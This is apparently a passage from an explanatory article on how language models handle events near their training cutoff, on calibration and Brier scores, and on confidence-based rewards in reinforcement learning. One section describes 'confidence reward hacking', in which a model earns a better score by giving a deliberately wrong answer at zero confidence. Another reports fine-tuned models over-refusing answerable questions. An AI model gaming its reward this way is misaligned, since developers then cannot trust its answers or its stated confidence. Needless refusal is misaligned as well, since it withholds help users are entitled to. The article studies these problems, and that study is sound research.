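The first statement is about the model's training data and the second is about the world. Whether one supports the other depends on the date of the event.

Suppose a model has no record of 2% of the major events that happened well before its training cutoff. It also has no record of events that never happened. If a reported event is dated well before the cutoff, a missing record is then strong evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio of 1 to 50. If the event is dated after the cutoff, the model would have no record whether or not it happened, so the ratio is 1 and the missing record is not evidence either way.

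Claude's first reply to WIRED blurred the two statements. It said the invasion "hasn't happened as of my knowledge cutoff in January 2025", which was true but irrelevant to a question about that morning. A better reply would have been:

> I have no record of this, but my training data ends in January 2025, so I wouldn't have one. I'll search for today's news.

If the search had found nothing, the assistant should have reported that too, and still not denied the event.

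This reasoning depends on a reliable cutoff date, which models may not have. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) compares models' actual knowledge of each quarter with the knowledge they claim. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance on facts from after the second quarter of 2021, but it claimed knowledge of events up to early 2023, and its developer gives a cutoff of December 2023. If such a model relied on the official date, it could deny an event from 2022 with great confidence. An assistant should therefore search even when an event falls a year or two before its stated cutoff.

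Reading the news doesn't fully solve the problem. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) studied how false articles affect models that forecast events. When asked whether passages were fabricated, the models labeled nearly half of the genuine news as fabricated, along with the false articles. Simply making a model more suspicious would therefore lead it to reject many true reports.

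Developers can also train the distinction directly. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the preferred of two answers to a question. The questions are about invented events in an imaginary future, where the model's knowledge ends in December 2035. For events before that date, the preferred answer is that the model has no record of them, and for later events, it is that they fall after the cutoff.

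In both cases, the rejected answer makes up facts about the event. The pairs therefore train a model not to invent facts, but they don't include the error ChatGPT made about Maduro. To train against that error, developers would need pairs in which the rejected answer flatly denies that a real event happened.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance. Likewise, a model is calibrated if about 70% of the claims it states with 70% confidence turn out to be true. One claim isn't enough to judge calibration, because a claim stated with 70% confidence may have been a reasonable estimate even if it proves false.

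The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how far stated confidence was from what happened:

Brier score = (q − outcome)²,

where q is the stated confidence and the outcome is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower scores are better. A model that states 90% scores 0.01 if the claim is true and 0.81 if it is false.

Suppose that claims of a certain kind, such as a newsletter's statement that a rule is in force, prove true 60% of the time. A model that always gives them 90% has an average score of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If it states 60%, the average is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. In general, if p is the true frequency, the average is

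p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first part is uncertainty that the model can't remove by changing its stated confidence. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong confidence, here 0.3² = 0.09. This penalty is zero only when q equals p, so a model gets its best average score by stating the true frequency. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful. Suppose half of a model's claims rest on published orders and prove true 90% of the time, while the other half rest on rumours and prove true 30% of the time. If the model assigns 60% confidence to every claim, it is perfectly calibrated, because 60% of all its claims are true. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.24. If it instead assigns 90% to the first kind and 30% to the second, its score improves to 0.15. Hedging every claim equally gives a worse score because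 it hides the difference in reliability between orders and rumours.

### Why grading only right and wrong rewards guessing

Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them partly to the way developers test models. Suppose a right answer earns one point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn none. A model with a 30% chance of being right then averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", and guessing never has a lower average score, however small the chance of being right. The researchers checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

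Search doesn't remove this incentive. When an assistant finds three pages that disagree about whether a rule is in force, a benchmark of this kind still rewards it for picking an answer.

The errors begin earlier, when a model first learns from a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, appear only once in the training data, a newly trained model should get at least 20% of such facts wrong. A minor order signed shortly before the cutoff may appear only once. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but not if the tests penalize that answer.

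The 2025 paper's remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer scores 1 point and "I don't know" scores zero. With a threshold of 75%, the deduction is 3 points (the paper gives 2, which must be a slip), so answering has a positive expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above 75%. A model with a 60% chance would average 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should say "I don't know".

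In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tried this on four models with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a safeguard in which a model answers twice and says "I don't know" if the answers disagree. The table shows the safeguard's effect when the question didn't mention any penalty. The figures for wrong answers come from the paper's scores, by subtraction.

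| Model | Right answers, without and with the safeguard | Wrong answers, without and with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

A developer who counted only right answers would reject the safeguard, although it cut GPT-5's errors by two thirds. The scoring method also changes the ranking. Opus 4.5 ranks last on right answers, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it narrowly beats GPT-5 and Grok 4 without the safeguard, because it declined to answer more often.

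When the questions stated how answers would be scored, the safeguard improved every model's score. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points. They would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions, so telling the models how they would be scored was not enough to make them cautious.

Three of the four researchers on the 2025 paper worked at OpenAI, which would benefit if people blamed the industry's benchmarks for its models' errors. The argument about incentives holds regardless, since anyone can redo the arithmetic. But a developer sets the rewards in its own training and can penalise wrong answers there without waiting for the benchmarks to change.

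### Adding confidence to the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many questions, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes the high-earning kinds of attempt more likely. The usual reward for questions with a known answer is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it has the same flaw as the benchmarks. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence, q, after its answer and subtracted the Brier score:

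Reward = correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The next table shows the reward for an answer that has a 60% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². For any answer, the model does best by stating q = p, which leaves a reward of p². Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right, so the confidence term gives it no incentive to give worse answers.

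The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The model therefore had to notice when its evidence was incomplete, much as an assistant must when its search has found the news stories but not the order.

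They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and its share of right answers.

| Training | HotpotQA: right answers | HotpotQA: calibration gap | Six other tests: right answers | Six other tests: calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
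| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

With the ordinary reward, the model was right 63% of the time, and the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy was 37 points, so its stated confidence was close to 100% on almost every answer. Adding the Brier term removed nearly all of this gap and lowered accuracy by about one point. In a separate run on mathematics problems, the gap fell from 26 to 10 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

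Asking for more reflection helped much less than training with the Brier term. When the researchers told the conventionally trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its gap on HotpotQA fell only from 37 to 34 points. The model trained with the Brier term had a gap of 9 points even without the analysis. This suggests that telling an assistant in its system prompt to be careful about its confidence won't achieve much by itself.

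On unfamiliar subjects, the gap of 21 points is less than half of what ordinary training left, but an assistant that is right 60% of the time when it states 80% confidence is still badly overconfident. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to two contradictory answers to the same question. A developer that wants calibrated answers about export controls or court orders would probably need to include such questions in training.

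### Ways to game a confidence reward

A model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. If the reward were only the negative Brier score, that answer would get 0, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stated at 60%, would average −0.24. Damani and colleagues avoid this problem by also rewarding correct answers.

Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, would be unsafe because logarithmic penalties have no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would still earn 0, so the model would learn to prefer it.

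*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) calls this "confidence reward hacking" and shows that it can happen with practical datasets as well as in theory. It gives conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration, and proves that rewards built on the thresholds of Kalai and colleagues can meet them, so developers can use either approach.

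*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), another follow-up, extends the method from one answer towards a distribution over several. For a disputed order, a model could then give 70% to "in force", 25% to "suspended" and 5% to "withdrawn", which is more useful than giving a probability only for the most likely answer.

*RL-ARC* (2026) bases the reward on the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as the confidence it states for its final answer. The two can differ. When Zhang and Stadie gave models two articles pointing in opposite directions, the models mentioned the conflict in their explanations but still made confident forecasts. A reward that takes the reasoning into account might help, although *RL-ARC* wasn't designed for conflicting sources.

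### Several claims in one answer

An answer about a policy event seldom consists of one claim. On 13 June 2026, an assistant explaining what had happened to Claude Fable might have had these degrees of confidence, all invented here:

| Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Fable is offline for everyone | 99% |
| The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter | 97% |
| The letter restricts only foreign access | 80% |
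| Officials first tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model | 60% |

If the four claims were independent, the chance that all of them were true would be about 46%. An assistant that gave only this number would be calibrated, but a user who only wanted to know whether Fable was working would be left doubting something almost certain.

One remedy is to reward each claim separately, but the people who write the training questions could first list the claims that a good answer must address. Without that list, adding up the rewards would encourage a model to pad its answer with easy facts, such as that Anthropic makes Claude, because the reward Damani and colleagues use is never negative on average for a calibrated claim. Averaging the rewards would encourage the model to leave out difficult claims, which are often the ones the user asked about.

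*Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) uses a second model as a critic to check each claim in an answer against what people could have known on a given date. If an event was publicly scheduled by that date but took place later, the critic accepts the claim that it "was scheduled" but not the claim that it happened. The same distinction separates a rule that is due to take effect from one that already has. However, a single invalid claim makes the whole answer count as wrong, and the critic gives a verdict, not a probability. The method is therefore only a partial solution, because it teaches a model to respect dates more than to say how sure it is of each claim.

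### When the truth comes out weeks later

HotpotQA has an answer key, so a developer can calculate the reward immediately. A new order may have no answer key until somebody publishes its text or a court rules. A developer could save the model's claims and confidence on the day, then calculate the reward when the answer is known. For example, on 13 June a model might have given a 50% probability to the claim that the Commerce Department's letter exempted green-card holders. The letter became public three days later, which settled the question.

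These delayed labels have an advantage over expected answers written by experts, who have to avoid hindsight. The Brier score can be calculated from known outcomes without rewarding hindsight, because over many events a model scores best by stating the probability that the evidence supported at the time. A model that guessed 99% and got lucky would lose that gain on later questions.

Forecasting researchers already test models this way. Zhang and Stadie scored forecasts against recorded outcomes, using questions from two prediction markets and ForecastBench, a public benchmark. Training on policy events would be harder. Damani and colleagues used 20,000 questions, and no year produces that many important AI policy disputes, so developers would have to add court cases, regulations and bills from other fields. Each label must also be correct for the date the question asks about, since "Fable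 is restricted" was true on 17 June and false on 1 July.

Developers can't label some claims true or false for training because the claims are never settled. The published letter settled who needed a licence, but no comparable evidence has settled why officials sent it. A model trained only on settled claims would get plenty of practice with documents and dates but very little with motives, where assistants most need to be cautious. Developers can partly address this by asking the model about testable consequences, such as whether a court will find that officials acted in retaliation, but two courts can disagree about that too, as they did in the Pentagon case.

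### A right answer from a bad source

A reward based only on the outcome is the same for an assistant that read the order and one that repeated a rumour that happened to be true. In forecasting, Zhang and Stadie found that false articles changed many of the models' forecasts but hardly changed their average accuracy, because the articles sometimes pointed in the direction that events later took. Average accuracy alone would not have shown that the models were relying on fabricated news.

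The Brier term helps somewhat. If anonymous posts of a certain kind are right half the time and a model states 90% whenever it relies on one, its average reward is 0.5² − 0.4² = 0.09, compared with 0.25 if it stated 50%. With enough examples, the model should learn to lower its confidence when such a post is its only evidence. But this works only if the weak sources share a feature the model can recognise, and a false report in a normally reliable newspaper may not have one.

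The model could also keep citing the post, since the reward doesn't account for links. Developers would need to grade the sources separately from the answer and include cases where a poor source is right and a good one is wrong. Schuster and colleagues' training against repetition bias likewise didn't depend on which claim was true.

### From a number to a sentence

Damani and colleagues had their model state its confidence as a number, but people don't normally talk that way. Kalai and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th" and note that an assistant can also signal doubt by hedging, leaving out details or asking a question. Calibration training doesn't check whether any of these conveys the model's confidence to the reader.

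If a model means 60% when it writes "probably" but a reader takes the word to mean 90%, the reader is as overconfident as the model in the earlier example and incurs the same penalty of 0.09, even though this model is perfectly calibrated. A number would avoid this misunderstanding but could cause another, because "63%" looks calculated when it may be a rough impression.

The tone of a denial can also do harm. Perplexity's answer suggested that claims of Maduro's capture came from misinformation, and CJR argued that answers like this might persuade users that somebody had manipulated them. This is a reasonable worry, but the Tow Center tested the chatbots without testing how readers responded to them. Simon's survey suggests that many readers would trust such an answer, though it doesn't show whether they would read "probably" and "60%" differently. Finding out would take an experiment that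 showed people the same answer in both forms and asked them how likely they thought the claim was.

Too much caution can also make an assistant less useful. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked models questions such as which city had hosted the most recent Summer Olympics. Models that had been through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, refused 54% of the questions and invented an answer to only 5%. Refusing avoids a false answer, but "Tokyo, as far as I know" would have been more useful from a model whose knowledge ended in 2023. If an assistant adds "this may be outdated" to both the text of a signed order and last week's rumour, the user can't tell which one to check.

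A hedge is safer when the assistant also gives the reason for its doubt, because readers may disagree about what a word like "probably" means. An assistant could write, "The order is probably still in force. The ministry signed it on 3 June, but I couldn't find out whether a court has suspended it since." Readers will then know to look for a court ruling.
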